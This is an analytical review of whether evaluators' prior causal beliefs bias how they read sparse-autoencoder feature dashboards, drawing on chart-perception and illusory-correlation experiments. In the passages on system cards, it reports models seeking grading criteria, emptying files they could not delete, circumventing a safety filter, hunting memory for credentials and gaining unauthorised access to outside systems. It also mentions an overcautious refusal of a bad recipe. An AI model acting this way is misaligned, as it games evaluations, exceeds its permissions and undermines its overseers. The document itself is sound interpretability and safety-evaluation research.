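# Do evaluators' causal beliefs distort how they read interpretability visualisations?

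## What interpretability dashboards show and how a causal belief could affect the reading

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Its results are often presented as dashboards that show how strongly one part of a model responds to a text, which texts activate it most, and which words it makes the model more likely to produce. Evaluators, who may be people or language models standing in for them, use these dashboards as evidence to judge how an AI model works or whether it is safe. Their judgements are often about cause, such as whether an internal signal made the model lie or merely accompanied the lie.

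People make the same kind of judgement when they read ordinary charts, and in experiments their prior beliefs about causes changed the causal conclusions they drew. No known experiment has measured such beliefs in people reading visualisations of model internals, so it is an open question whether the effect carries over. Arguments on either side rely on analogy with charts and on indirect evidence from interpretability research.

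### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every unit inside the model takes on a number, its activation, and the activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector. Most units do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers treat as standing for one thing. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a network can hold more features than it has units because each feature uses its own combination of units.

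To pull features apart, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x is the vector of activations at one token, b is a constant offset, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f(x) is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive. Training reduces both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the feature activations. Penalising this sum keeps most features at zero on any given token. In the run the team examined most closely, the autoencoder turned 512 units into 4,096 features after training on 8 billion activation samples.

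Training yields a numbered list of unlabelled directions, which a person or another model names afterwards. Bricken's team took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular underlying structure. One concept can split across several features, and a specialised feature can carry part of a broader property, so a feature that reads zero does not prove that the model lacks the information.

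### The panels of a feature dashboard

An interpretability dashboard shows the evidence about one feature on one screen: its label, top examples, activation statistics and effects on output. Neuronpedia, a public site, offers search over 50 million features and related vectors, and most of its features have a dashboard.

An example with an invented feature and invented readings helps to keep the panels apart. Suppose an SAE on a language model has a feature, number 4127, that is labelled "deception" and is active in transcripts where the model misleads a user.

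The feature label is a short description of the feature, written by a person or a language model. Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, explains that the site's operators often show a feature's strongest examples to a language model and ask it what the feature is about. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis and class it as weak evidence when only selected activating examples support it. So the word "deception" on feature 4127's page is a guess, perhaps a good one, about a small number of passages.

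Those passages are the top-activating examples, in which the feature reached its highest values. They leave out passages where the feature activates moderately or weakly, and passages where the concept is present but the feature does not activate. An evaluator who sees ten swindles at the top of feature 4127's page cannot tell whether the feature also activates, more weakly, on ordinary sales talk.

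The activation histogram covers the feature's whole range by counting how often it takes each value. It becomes informative about a concept once there is an independent measure of that concept. Bricken and colleagues had such a measure for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because Arabic characters have their own Unicode blocks. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The feature also missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. Deceptive text has no characters of its own to identify it, so a histogram for feature 4127 would show how often and how strongly the feature fires, but nothing about deception until someone had decided which texts are deceptive.

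A density figure usually appears next to the histogram and gives the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. One Neuronpedia page lists a density of 0.003% for a feature that promotes the word "dashboard". That would be about 94 of the roughly 3.1 million tokens in the page's sample, which is not much text for learning what a feature does.

Another panel lists the output words whose scores the feature raises and lowers most. A language model gives every candidate for the next token one of these scores, called a logit, before it picks one. The list comes from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights, without running any text, so it estimates a direct effect. The estimate can overstate the feature's influence because, as Bricken and colleagues note, the effect may be too small to matter at the activations that actually occur, or the feature may activate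 only where other features have already made those words very unlikely. They concluded from further tests that neither happened in their one-layer model. In a deeper model, the estimate also omits whatever later layers do with the feature.

A feature's label may not match the words the feature makes more likely. One Neuronpedia page labels a feature "documentation links and related topics", yet the feature makes the word "documentation" less likely and words such as "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" more likely. The label could still be accurate if the feature responds to links in software manuals and helps predict the headings that come next. But a reader who took the label as a description of what the feature makes the model write would wrongly expect it to make "documentation" more likely.

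Intervention results differ because the researcher changes a feature inside the model and observes what happens to the output. When Bricken's team set the Arabic feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and the outputs were consistent with their interpretation of it. Such a result shows that the edit affects the output, provided the method changes nothing else. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so a researcher who swaps in the edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by adding only the intended change to the original activations.

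Evaluators also see attribution charts, which show scores for how much each input or feature contributed to a model's output. Evaluators can usefully compare any of these displays with a random baseline, which is the result the same method gives on an untrained model or with randomly chosen components. If an untrained model produces feature pages as tidy as feature 4127's, the tidiness of that page is not evidence of anything the trained model learned.

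### Three claims about one feature

An evaluator who finds feature 4127's page convincing could go on to assert any of the following.

| Claim | For feature 4127 | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The feature is active when the model misleads a user | New transcripts, including honest ones that closely resemble the dishonest ones |
| Effect | Changing the feature changes how often the model misleads users | A controlled intervention, with equally large changes to other features for comparison |
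| Mechanism | The model ordinarily uses the feature to produce misleading answers | Interventions, plus tests of other routes to the same behaviour |

Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction with a milder example, in which a feature may predict sentiment, let a researcher steer sentiment, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment, and each possibility needs its own test. A mechanism claim is the claim that a particular part of the model produces a particular behaviour. This kind of claim matters most for safety because it concerns what the model will do when nobody is editing it.

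A feature's activity alone is weak evidence of its role in the model's behaviour. Feature 4127 might be active because the model is reading about deception, or because it is about to decline to deceive. Finding that an edit changes the output is stronger evidence, but the edit can work through a route that the unedited model does not use. The survey's example is a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who made an edit along a direction with two components. One component tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the signal from the first to the second, which changed the model's answer. Conversely, switching off a feature that the model does use may change nothing if the model has another route to the same behaviour.

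Some researchers acknowledge these limits themselves. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor at Barclays that takes SAE features from an AI agent just before it acts and predicts whether the agent needs an outside tool. They set the most important features to zero to see how far the monitor's prediction shifted, and they state that the result is evidence about the monitor and does not establish what causes the agent's decision. A monitor on the raw activations predicted better, but they kept the SAE version because people can inspect its features and labels in an audit.

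### Feature readings as evidence in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting its tests of the model. Several figures set a transcript excerpt beside panels that show which examples activate a feature most and how the feature affects output words. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated as the model considered this plan.

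The transcripts showed what the model had done. From the feature readings, Anthropic also concluded that when the model broke rules, it often had active features indicating "some degree of awareness" that the action was unsafe or forbidden. A second technique, which turns activations into sentences, supported this, though Anthropic warns that it can make up details. The company was more careful about some episodes. When the model worked around a safety filter, for instance, Anthropic read the active features as tracking the circumvention of a check, not as a sign that the model represented the circumvention as wrong.

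The same document shows that a feature's label can mislead readers about its causal effect. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strongly amplifying the feature suppressed the search, often because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but because the model did not consider the memory search and did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden act and something like disapproval of it. Likewise, the activity claim about feature 4127 could be true even if the feature suppresses deception, contrary to the obvious mechanism claim that it drives deception.

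Later documents vary in how much weight they give to evidence from model internals. In the executive summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It judged that interpretability "weakly suggests" a mismatch between what Mythos 5 stated and its internal state. The firmer evidence came from editing the facts the model saw and rerunning it from points in the transcript.

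Language models are also starting to do the first reading, working from sentences instead of charts. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside machine-written descriptions of the activations, looking for places where the internal state differed from the model's words. Claude grouped the findings, and humans reviewed the groups.

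### Where a causal prior could enter

A causal prior is a belief, held before seeing the data, about how strongly one thing causes another. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) measured causal priors by giving people pairs of variable names without a chart and asking them to rate each pair from 1 (no relation) to 5 (a high causal relation). They distinguished this prior from the visualised association, which is the strength of the statistical relation shown in a chart, and set that association at five levels between 0 and 1. They also distinguished it from the perceived causal relationship, which is how strongly a reader says one variable causes another after seeing the chart. A follow-up, *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (2026), examines how priors affect which patterns readers pick out.

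In those experiments, Wang and colleagues took care over shared meaning. For ordinary charts, this means that readers agree on what a plotted variable stands for. For interpretability dashboards, the readers' understanding must also match what the model computes. Five people with no more than a high-school education checked that the public would understand the variable names, and after their comments "RAM size" became "computer speed". Wang and colleagues also included one pair with no meaning, "Variable A" and "Variable B". An unnamed feature resembles Variable A. Once somebody labels it "deception", it looks like a familiar concept to every reader, although nobody may have checked that the word fits what the model computes.

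If an evaluator already believes that models lie because of an internal representation of deception, that belief could affect which features they examine. A search for "deception" will bring up feature 4127 and miss a feature with a duller label that has more to do with the behaviour. Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview likewise began from a predetermined list of concepts that included deception, and its steering tests used features that researchers expected to be relevant based on their interpretations. This is a sensible way to search thousands of features, but it means that expectations shape the evidence before anyone looks at a panel.

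A causal belief could also affect how an evaluator names a feature. The same ten passages might support "deception", "fraud", "persuasion" or "stories about liars", and only some of those names suggest a cause of lying. When reading the dashboard, the evaluator may then treat the feature's activity as the mechanism that produces lying, because the causal story already seems obvious. The evaluator would ask more questions about the same histogram if the feature were called "punctuation in lists".

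The last point at which a causal belief could affect the reading is when results are reported to other people. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article about the April system card, told readers that the model's inner workings "suggest that it knew" its actions were rule-breaking. That is close to what Anthropic had written about the rare cover-up cases, but the headline drops "suggest". Someone who reads the headline first already has a prior when they look at the feature panels. A prior could distort an assessment at any of these points, but none of this proves that one has distorted a published assessment.

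### Four answers

One view is that the finding from charts carries over, and evaluators' causal priors shift the conclusions they draw from dashboards. A second is that the comparison fails, because a causal prior needs variables with a shared meaning, and features have no shared meaning until someone names them. A third is that priors do influence the reading but this is justified, since evaluators with sound background knowledge should weigh a picture against what they already know. The last is that the problem lies in the pictures, which are weak evidence about mechanisms no matter who reads them.

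## The view that causal beliefs shape the reading: evidence from ordinary charts

In experiments with ordinary charts, readers' prior causal beliefs changed their ratings of causation across dozens of everyday topics, which pattern they mentioned first, and their estimates of a correlation that had a correct value. These effects were not limited to careless readers or odd topics, so they are a reason for concern in safety evaluations. None of these readers looked at a model's internals, so the evidence supports only by analogy the view that causal beliefs shape how evaluators read interpretability visualisations.

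### Rating causes with and without a chart

In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang's team asked two groups of online participants the same questions, one group without charts and one with them. Each question asked how far a rise in one thing would cause a rise in another, such as computer speed and laptop prices, or study time and grades. Of the 56 pairs, 50 came from ten popular public datasets, five came from a collection of absurd correlations (such as the divorce rate in Maine and margarine consumption), and one was the meaningless pair "Variable A" and "Variable B".

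The 92 people in the first study rated causal claims without seeing any charts. They agreed closely about the least and most plausible claims. Eighty-six gave the lowest possible rating to the claim that ice cream sales cause shark attacks, and 85 gave a 4 or a 5 to the claim that drinking alcohol causes liver disorders. Their ratings varied much more for claims in the middle of the range. The team used the average rating for each pair of variables as its causal prior. Across the 56 pairs, these priors had a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of about 0.83.

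In the second study, 229 new people answered the same 56 questions with a chart above each one. The team made up the data to show five evenly spaced levels of association, from 0 to 1. Line charts ranged from flat at level 0 to a 45-degree slope at level 1. Bar charts had two bars, which were equal at level 0, while at level 1 one was half as tall as the other. Scatterplots ranged from no correlation to a nearly perfect one. The axes had no numbers. Each person saw each pair once, at a random level, so every combination of pair and level received between 44 and 48 ratings.

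Charts were randomly assigned, so some readers saw a strong association for a pair while others saw none for the same pair, and any difference between their ratings must come from the chart or from chance. The team could not randomly assign priors, because a prior comes with its topic. Pairs with high priors may also be more familiar or easier to picture, and the experiment cannot separate those qualities from the belief about cause.

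### How much the prior counts

Wang's team fitted a regression that predicts the perceived causal relationship from the prior, the association and the type of chart. For line charts it comes to:

rating ≈ 0.91 + 0.56 × prior + 1.74 × association − 0.14 × prior × association

To see what this means, take one pair with a prior of 2.01 and another with a prior of 3.66, which are one standard deviation below and above the mean. For the second pair on the steepest chart, the rating is 0.91 + 0.56 × 3.66 + 1.74 − 0.14 × 3.66, or about 4.19. The other combinations work the same way:

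| Causal prior of the pair | Flat line (association 0) | Steepest line (association 1) | Change due to the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2.01) | 2.04 | 3.49 | about 1.5 |
| High (3.66) | 2.96 | 4.19 | about 1.2 |
| Change due to the prior | about 0.9 | about 0.7 | |

Two people looking at the same flat line would give causal ratings almost one point apart on a five-point scale if one chart named a plausible pair of variables and the other an implausible pair. By the same equation, an implausible pair needs an association of about 0.63 to get the same rating as a plausible pair whose chart shows no association.

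Over this range, the chart still affected ratings more than the prior did. Readers rated an implausible pair with a steep line (3.49) above a plausible pair with a flat one (2.96). A flat line also brought the plausible pair's rating well below the 3.66 that people gave it without a chart. Priors could therefore distort how evaluators read dashboards even if evaluators respond to the evidence, as long as they start with different beliefs and only partly revise them.

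The last term in the equation is negative, so the chart affects ratings less when the prior is high. Across all chart types, the team estimates that going from no association to full association raises ratings by 1.26 points for low-prior pairs and 1.01 for high-prior pairs. However, the regression's separate adjustments for bar charts change the −0.14 to roughly +0.10, so bar charts affected ratings slightly more when the prior was high. For scatterplots, the figure is close to zero. The evidence that strong beliefs weaken a chart's effect therefore comes mostly from line charts. The finding that priors raise ratings is better supported, because the coefficient on the prior is about 0.5 or more for all three chart types.

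Comparisons between chart types have a further problem, because no pair appeared in more than one type. The team used line charts for data over time, bars for categories and scatterplots for continuous measurements, and all five absurd pairs were line charts. The association affected ratings about twice as strongly in line charts as in scatterplots, but readers may have been reacting to the topics rather than the chart type.

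It is less clear how far the result applies to a single evaluator, because one group reported priors without seeing a chart and a separate group rated charts without reporting priors. The coefficient of 0.56 shows that topics people generally regard as causal receive higher ratings, but not that a reader with a stronger belief gives a higher rating than a more sceptical reader of the same chart. The same coefficient could also arise if some readers ignored the chart and answered from general knowledge while others looked only at the chart. The whole regression explains 17% of the variation in ratings, so much depends on the individual or on chance.

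The paper's p-values also look too small. The prior takes only 56 values, one for each pair, yet the 14,404 degrees of freedom imply that the regression treats every rating as a separate piece of evidence. That number is also hard to reconcile with the size of the study, since 229 people rating 56 pairs would produce 12,824 ratings. The effect is large enough that it would probably remain in a stricter analysis, though with a wider margin of error.

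### The second model and its built-in correlation

Wang's team also offers a simpler model, which predicts how far a chart moves people away from the prior. With everything on a scale from 0 to 1, it is:

rating − prior ≈ 0.06 + 0.37 × (association − prior)

In the team's interpretation, a disagreement between chart and prior contributes 0.37 of its size to the final judgement. If the prior is 0.2 and the chart shows an association of 0.8, the disagreement is 0.6 and the model predicts a rise of about 0.28. The model explains 22% of the variation, slightly more than the full regression.

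The trouble is that the prior is subtracted on both sides. When a pair has a low prior, both differences tend to be large, and when it has a high prior both tend to be small or negative. This produces a positive slope even if readers pay no attention to anything. Suppose they had picked their ratings at random. The expected slope would then be the variance of the priors divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the association levels:

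slope = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.125) ≈ 0.25

The 0.04 is the square of about 0.21, which is the standard deviation of 0.83 converted to the shorter scale, and 0.125 is the variance of five equally common levels between 0 and 1. A slope of 0.37 is above what random ratings would give, but it is much closer to 0.25 than to zero. It does not mean that charts account for 37% of people's judgements.

Charts also seemed to raise ratings for pairs with very low priors and lower them for pairs with very high priors. The team warns that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme the second time. The first regression analysis is better evidence because it does not subtract the prior from the rating.

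People also rated their confidence in each answer. For pairs with middling priors, those who saw a chart were on average more confident than those who saw only the names, whatever level of association the chart showed. For pairs with extreme priors, those who saw a chart were on average less confident. The corresponding regression explains only 2% of the variation in confidence. If something similar happened with model internals, a dashboard full of panels could make an undecided evaluator more certain even when the panels showed very little.

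### Which pattern readers notice

Readers rate cause at the end of reading a chart, but their prior beliefs could also influence them earlier, when they decide what the chart shows. *Contextualization or Rationalization?* examines this earlier stage using scatterplots that people can reasonably describe in two ways.

Wang's team started with 30 unlabelled scatterplots that contained both an upward trend and separate clusters of points. Ten people said which of the two stood out more, and the team kept the nine plots that split them five to five. It then labelled these plots with pairs of variable names from the top and bottom quarters of the earlier list of priors. Sixty people online each saw nine of the resulting charts and typed their main observation, followed by any others. Another ten people, all familiar with statistical graphs, talked through nine charts in person and drew on printed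 copies.

The online answers differed sharply with the names:

| Main observation | Charts with at least one strong prior (360 answers) | Charts with only weak priors (180 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses explicitly causal language | 123 (34%) | 5 (under 3%), or none |
| Is about the trend | 320 (89%) | 56 (31%) |
| Is about the clusters | 31 (9%) | 45 (25%) |

The paper is inconsistent about the top right-hand cell. It gives a count of 5 in 180 but then states that there was no explicitly causal language for weak priors. Both figures are far below 34%. Under weak priors, people were also far more likely to lead with outliers or the range of the values, and 42% of their answers used uncertain language.

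Some of the comparisons use the same pattern of dots with different labels. When the labels were engine horsepower and car price, readers wrote that more horsepower "leads to" a higher price. When they were savings and credit risk, readers still described the trend, but none of them used causal words. The difference was bigger for a weaker pattern. Several people described a harmful effect of smoking when the labels were smoking and liver disorder, but all ten online readers reported no correlation when the labels were heart rate and income. So the labels affected both whether people reported a relationship and whether they called it causal.

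These results have three limitations. The two team members who classified the answers almost certainly knew which variables were involved, because the answers named them. Their high agreement on the 45 answers that both coded shows consistency but does not rule out a shared expectation. People also use causal wording loosely, so someone who writes that drinking "hurts grades" may only be describing the pattern of dots. Finally, readers would not expect a correlation in most of the weak-prior pairs either, so the effect may come partly from beliefs about correlation rather than cause.

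### Contextualisation and rationalisation

In interviews with ten people, Wang's team describes two habits that help explain how readers arrive at these answers. In contextualisation, a reader accepts a pattern that fits their prior belief and adds background knowledge to it. In rationalisation, a reader explains away a pattern that conflicts with their prior belief, usually with something that is not in the chart. All ten did both at some point, and six did both while discussing a single chart.

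One person looking at horsepower and price said the chart fitted their assumption, and suggested that the highest dots were race cars and the lowest were economy cars. Another, looking at savings and credit risk, said they were shocked. They proposed that people with more savings also make riskier investments, and then that the data might come from people who like risk. Three of the ten said they did not trust some of the charts. One wrote "Don't trust it" on a plot in which grades rose with coffee consumption.

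The objections in the second and third cases were good ones, since a hidden third variable or a skewed sample can produce a misleading trend. But they apply equally well to the chart of horsepower and price, where larger and more luxurious cars might have both bigger engines and higher prices. Readers tended to raise these objections when they disliked the conclusion. This tendency may be a more serious problem for someone evaluating an AI model than a half-point shift on a rating scale, because they would check expected findings less than unexpected ones.

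The team also swapped the axes on three charts. Charts usually put the supposed cause along the bottom and the effect up the side, but these put blood pressure along the bottom and alcohol consumption up the side. Every reader still described alcohol as affecting blood pressure. A scatterplot cannot show which variable causes the other, so the direction had to come from what readers already believed. This was a small test with a single pair of variables, and it is unclear how much attention people pay to the axis convention.

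### Reading a correlation off the page

These experiments have no correct answer for judgements of cause, so they can't show whether a shift towards the prior is an error. Estimates of correlation, however, can be checked against the data. Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, taught people to estimate correlations from scatterplots, with worked examples and feedback, and then tested whether their beliefs interfered with their estimates.

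Participants first estimated the correlation in four plots whose axes were labelled only "X" and "Y". After an unrelated task, they saw the same plots with real variable names on the axes. Two pairs of variables were ones people tend to have opinions about (gun ownership and violent crime, and environmental regulation and air quality). The other two were silly, such as the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed that each pair was positively correlated. These ratings allow each person's estimates to be compared with their own beliefs, which fills a gap in the 2024 study.

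People estimated correlations quite accurately when the plots were labelled with plain letters. In the first experiment, with 295 participants, the average estimates for two plots with a true correlation of 0.4 were 0.42 and 0.40. Xiong and colleagues found that real names shifted estimates towards people's beliefs, by about 0.1 upwards for those who believed in the relationship and about 0.1 downwards for those who did not. A second experiment, with 300 people, measured beliefs before showing any of the test plots and found nearly the same effect. In a control experiment, 153 people saw letters both times, and their second estimates differed from those of people who had seen real names, so fatigue or repetition is unlikely to explain the shift.

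The figure of 0.1 is somewhat high. The fitted slope is about 0.025 of correlation for each step on the belief scale, so going from 1 to 7 changes the estimate by about 0.15, not 0.2. The averages also suggest that disbelief lowered estimates more than belief raised them. Real names lowered the average estimate for one 0.4 plot from 0.38 to about 0.26 in the second experiment, while the largest average increase in either experiment was under 0.03. The clearest result is that people underestimate a correlation they find implausible. For dashboards, that would mean an evaluator is more likely to overlook a real association in a feature with an unpromising label than to see a strong association where there is a weak one.

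The experiments cannot show whether beliefs changed what people saw or only what they reported. Someone might look at a cloud of points, decide that anything from 0.3 to 0.5 would be reasonable, and report the end that suits their opinion. The distinction may not matter much for a written safety assessment, since the number on the page would be the same, but it does matter for deciding how to correct the problem.

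### Readers with training

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, so a researcher who has looked at thousands of features might reasonably expect to do better. The closest precedent for trained readers is older work in clinical psychology, which used drawings and test scores instead of charts.

In the 1960s many clinicians used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure and the clinician infers personality traits from it. In 1967 the psychologists Chapman and Chapman asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which traits (recounted in Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015, *Illusory Correlation*). Ninety-one percent said unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Earlier research had found that these links do not hold.

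Chapman and Chapman then gave students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly drawn it. They had paired the statements with the drawings at random, so the two were unrelated. The students nevertheless reported largely the same links as the clinicians, including the one between eyes and suspiciousness. In 1969 they repeated the exercise with the Rorschach inkblot test and got a similar result. Chapman and Chapman called this illusory correlation, in which people report a relationship between two things that are unrelated, more weakly related than reported, or related in the opposite direction.

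The clinicians reported what they had come to believe and did not judge the random pairings. Their answers therefore do not prove that experts see what they expect in random data, though they are often taken as proof. They do show that professional experience had not corrected a false belief, and the students' answers show how easily such a belief can seem to be confirmed. Neither set of answers directly tests how trained readers judge data with a known answer.

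A 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham comes closer. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire with ten clinical scales. The test's publishers had replaced the scales' original names, such as "Depression" and "Psychopathic deviate", with numbers, but Dowling and Graham suspected that many clinicians still thought in terms of the names. They told participants the names and showed them scales paired with descriptions of behaviour, arranged so that no description went with one scale more than another. As Watts and colleagues describe the results, undergraduates saw a relationship for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the test saw one for nine. This single comparison between two groups of students provides no evidence that training protects people from seeing relationships that aren't there, though it doesn't establish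 that training makes them worse.

Prior beliefs can shape people's judgements even when the data contain real correlations. In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000), participants with no knowledge of graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting, looked through 40 handwriting samples paired with invented personality profiles. When the pairings were random, their judgements agreed with graphologists' claims, for example that large handwriting goes with egotism. In a second experiment, King and Koehler built in correlations of almost 1, which matched the graphologists' claims for some participants and reversed them for others, so that large handwriting went with modesty. Judgements still leaned towards the claims after allowing for the actual correlations.

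King and Koehler traced the bias to the meanings of the words. "Large" seems to go with "egotism", and a regular rhythm with a reliable person. This association is looser than a causal prior, since people can make it without believing that egotism enlarges handwriting. But it may be closer to what happens on a dashboard, where the label and the behaviour under investigation can share a word.

To find out whether two things are related, a reader needs four counts: cases with both, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Watts and colleagues describe research showing that people rely largely on the count of cases with both, which partly explains illusory correlation. A list of top-activating examples encourages this habit, because an evaluator can count the deceptive examples in it but has no figures for deceptive passages without the feature, or for passages with neither.

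### What the view predicts for feature 4127

Suppose two evaluators look at the same panel for the invented feature 4127, labelled "deception". It plots the feature's activation against the share of answers in which the model misleads the user. One evaluator already believes that models lie because of an internal representation of deception. The other doubts it. If their priors were 3.66 and 2.01 and the line-chart equation applied to them, the first would rate the causal relationship at 2.96 and the second at 2.04 when the panel showed no association. With the strongest association, they would rate it at 4.19 and 3.49. Nobody should expect these exact numbers, which come from averages over everyday topics, but the view does predict that the believer will give higher ratings throughout and that both evaluators will respond to the data.

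The two should also describe the panel differently. The points might rise from left to right but fall into two clumps, because all the high-activation transcripts come from a single role-playing exercise. The believer would then tend to report that deception increases with the feature. The sceptic would be more likely to notice the clumps, and might ask whether the exercise explains both the activation and the lying. If the feature becomes active only after the model has written something misleading, the believer may still describe it as the cause, much as readers did with alcohol and blood pressure when the axes were swapped.

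An intervention would reveal the difference in scrutiny. If amplifying feature 4127 made the model lie more, the believer would be inclined to accept the result without asking how equally large changes to other features affect lying. If amplifying it made the model more honest, they would probably look for faults, such as an unrealistically strong edit or a poor SAE. Either objection could be correct, but the view predicts that evaluators would raise them more often after the unwelcome result. There is less evidence for this case than for the others, because the 2024 experiment used only positive associations and never showed people a chart that contradicted the relationship they were asked about.

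Experience with interpretability would not be enough to remove these differences. But they should shrink, and perhaps disappear, if the page showed only the feature's number, 4127, and examples too varied to suggest a name. Readers of the ordinary charts already knew what horsepower and car prices were, and their causal beliefs were about those things. An evaluator looking at feature 4127 has nothing comparable to hold a belief about until somebody names the feature "deception".

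## The view that the comparison fails because model internals have no shared meaning

The chart experiments may not apply to dashboards at all if features have no shared meaning. An experimenter can show that a causal prior shifts people's judgements only if readers understand the variables in the same way and most of them hold the same beliefs about those variables. Features meet neither condition, so people who read dashboards may have no common prior that an experimenter could measure or that could explain their mistakes.

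The chart experiments relied heavily on agreement among raters. The 2024 study used each pair's average rating as its prior, which describes a belief only if the raters all had the same thing in mind. Wang's team was stricter in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, using only pairs whose ratings had varied little and which five new people all classed the same way, as either "an obvious causation" or "totally not causal". The team wanted beliefs that come from conventional wisdom and do not depend on expertise, and acknowledges that researchers may need to measure each person's own beliefs for niche or controversial subjects, where people share no such beliefs.

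Feature 4127, the invented "deception" feature, is so niche that evaluators may not share an understanding of what it is. If researchers averaged many evaluators' estimates of how strongly it causes a model to lie, the result might mix beliefs about several different things.

This objection is stronger against the method than against the effect. An evaluator's belief can distort a reading even if nobody else shares it. Xiong and colleagues compared each person's correlation estimates with that person's own beliefs and still found a shift. The prediction that evaluators will lean the same way by a predictable amount may not carry over to interpretability visualisations.

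### Three ways for meaning to be missing

The claim that features have no shared meaning can refer to three different problems.

A feature may have no name. An SAE produces only a number and a direction for feature 4127, and an evaluator who sees nothing else has no reason to connect the feature with lying. Adding a label solves this problem but not the other two.

Evaluators may also use the same word to mean different things. One may count any false statement as deception, while another requires an intention to mislead, and a third includes a villain's lies in a story the model is writing. All three could look at the same panel and agree that the deception feature is active, without noticing that they define deception differently. A written definition with borderline examples would help.

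The hardest case is a feature that follows a pattern people have no concept for. Feature 4127 might respond to any text in which one party has to decide something and the other knows more. That would include many swindles, but also medical consent forms and poker commentary. Evaluators could agree perfectly about the meaning of "deception" and still be wrong about the feature, because their shared concept doesn't match the pattern the feature follows.

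These problems affect causal priors differently. If a feature has no name, evaluators cannot connect it to their beliefs about lying. If its name is ambiguous, evaluators have beliefs about slightly different things, so some may overestimate an effect while others underestimate it. If a familiar word is used for an unfamiliar concept, evaluators can share a prior based on its usual meaning, just as chart readers shared beliefs about horsepower, but that prior is about something other than what the chart plots. The view that the comparison fails is therefore most convincing for features without names.

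### Concepts without words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing some concepts the other lacks. They expect that even the concepts in the overlap would turn out to differ on close inspection.

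The clearest examples from Hewitt's team come from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and the team thinks people still don't understand the general idea behind it. In 2023 Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts, though these pupils were among the best players in the world.

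Hewitt and colleagues propose to remedy this by coining new words. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment. They argue that this lessens confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An evaluator who read "deception-M" on feature 4127's page might be slower to assume that all their beliefs about lying apply to it.

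The team tested whether new words can control a model by adding a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and training only the vector that represents it. The training data paired a preferred answer with a rejected one, so the word came to stand for the difference between them. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Unmodified Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions, but it met them much more often with the new word.

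Another word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen target. Guessing uniformly at random would give a 69% chance after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Both words carry a human concept to the model, but dashboards need to carry the model's concepts to humans. In the one experiment that tried this, Gemma scored its own answers and the team trained a word on the difference between the best and worst. Answers that were "extremely good" in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, and "extremely not good" ones averaged 3.2. Asked for an extremely not-good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Most people would expect a bad recipe, so the model's "good" seems to differ from theirs. But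 none of these experiments measured whether new words make human readers less biased.

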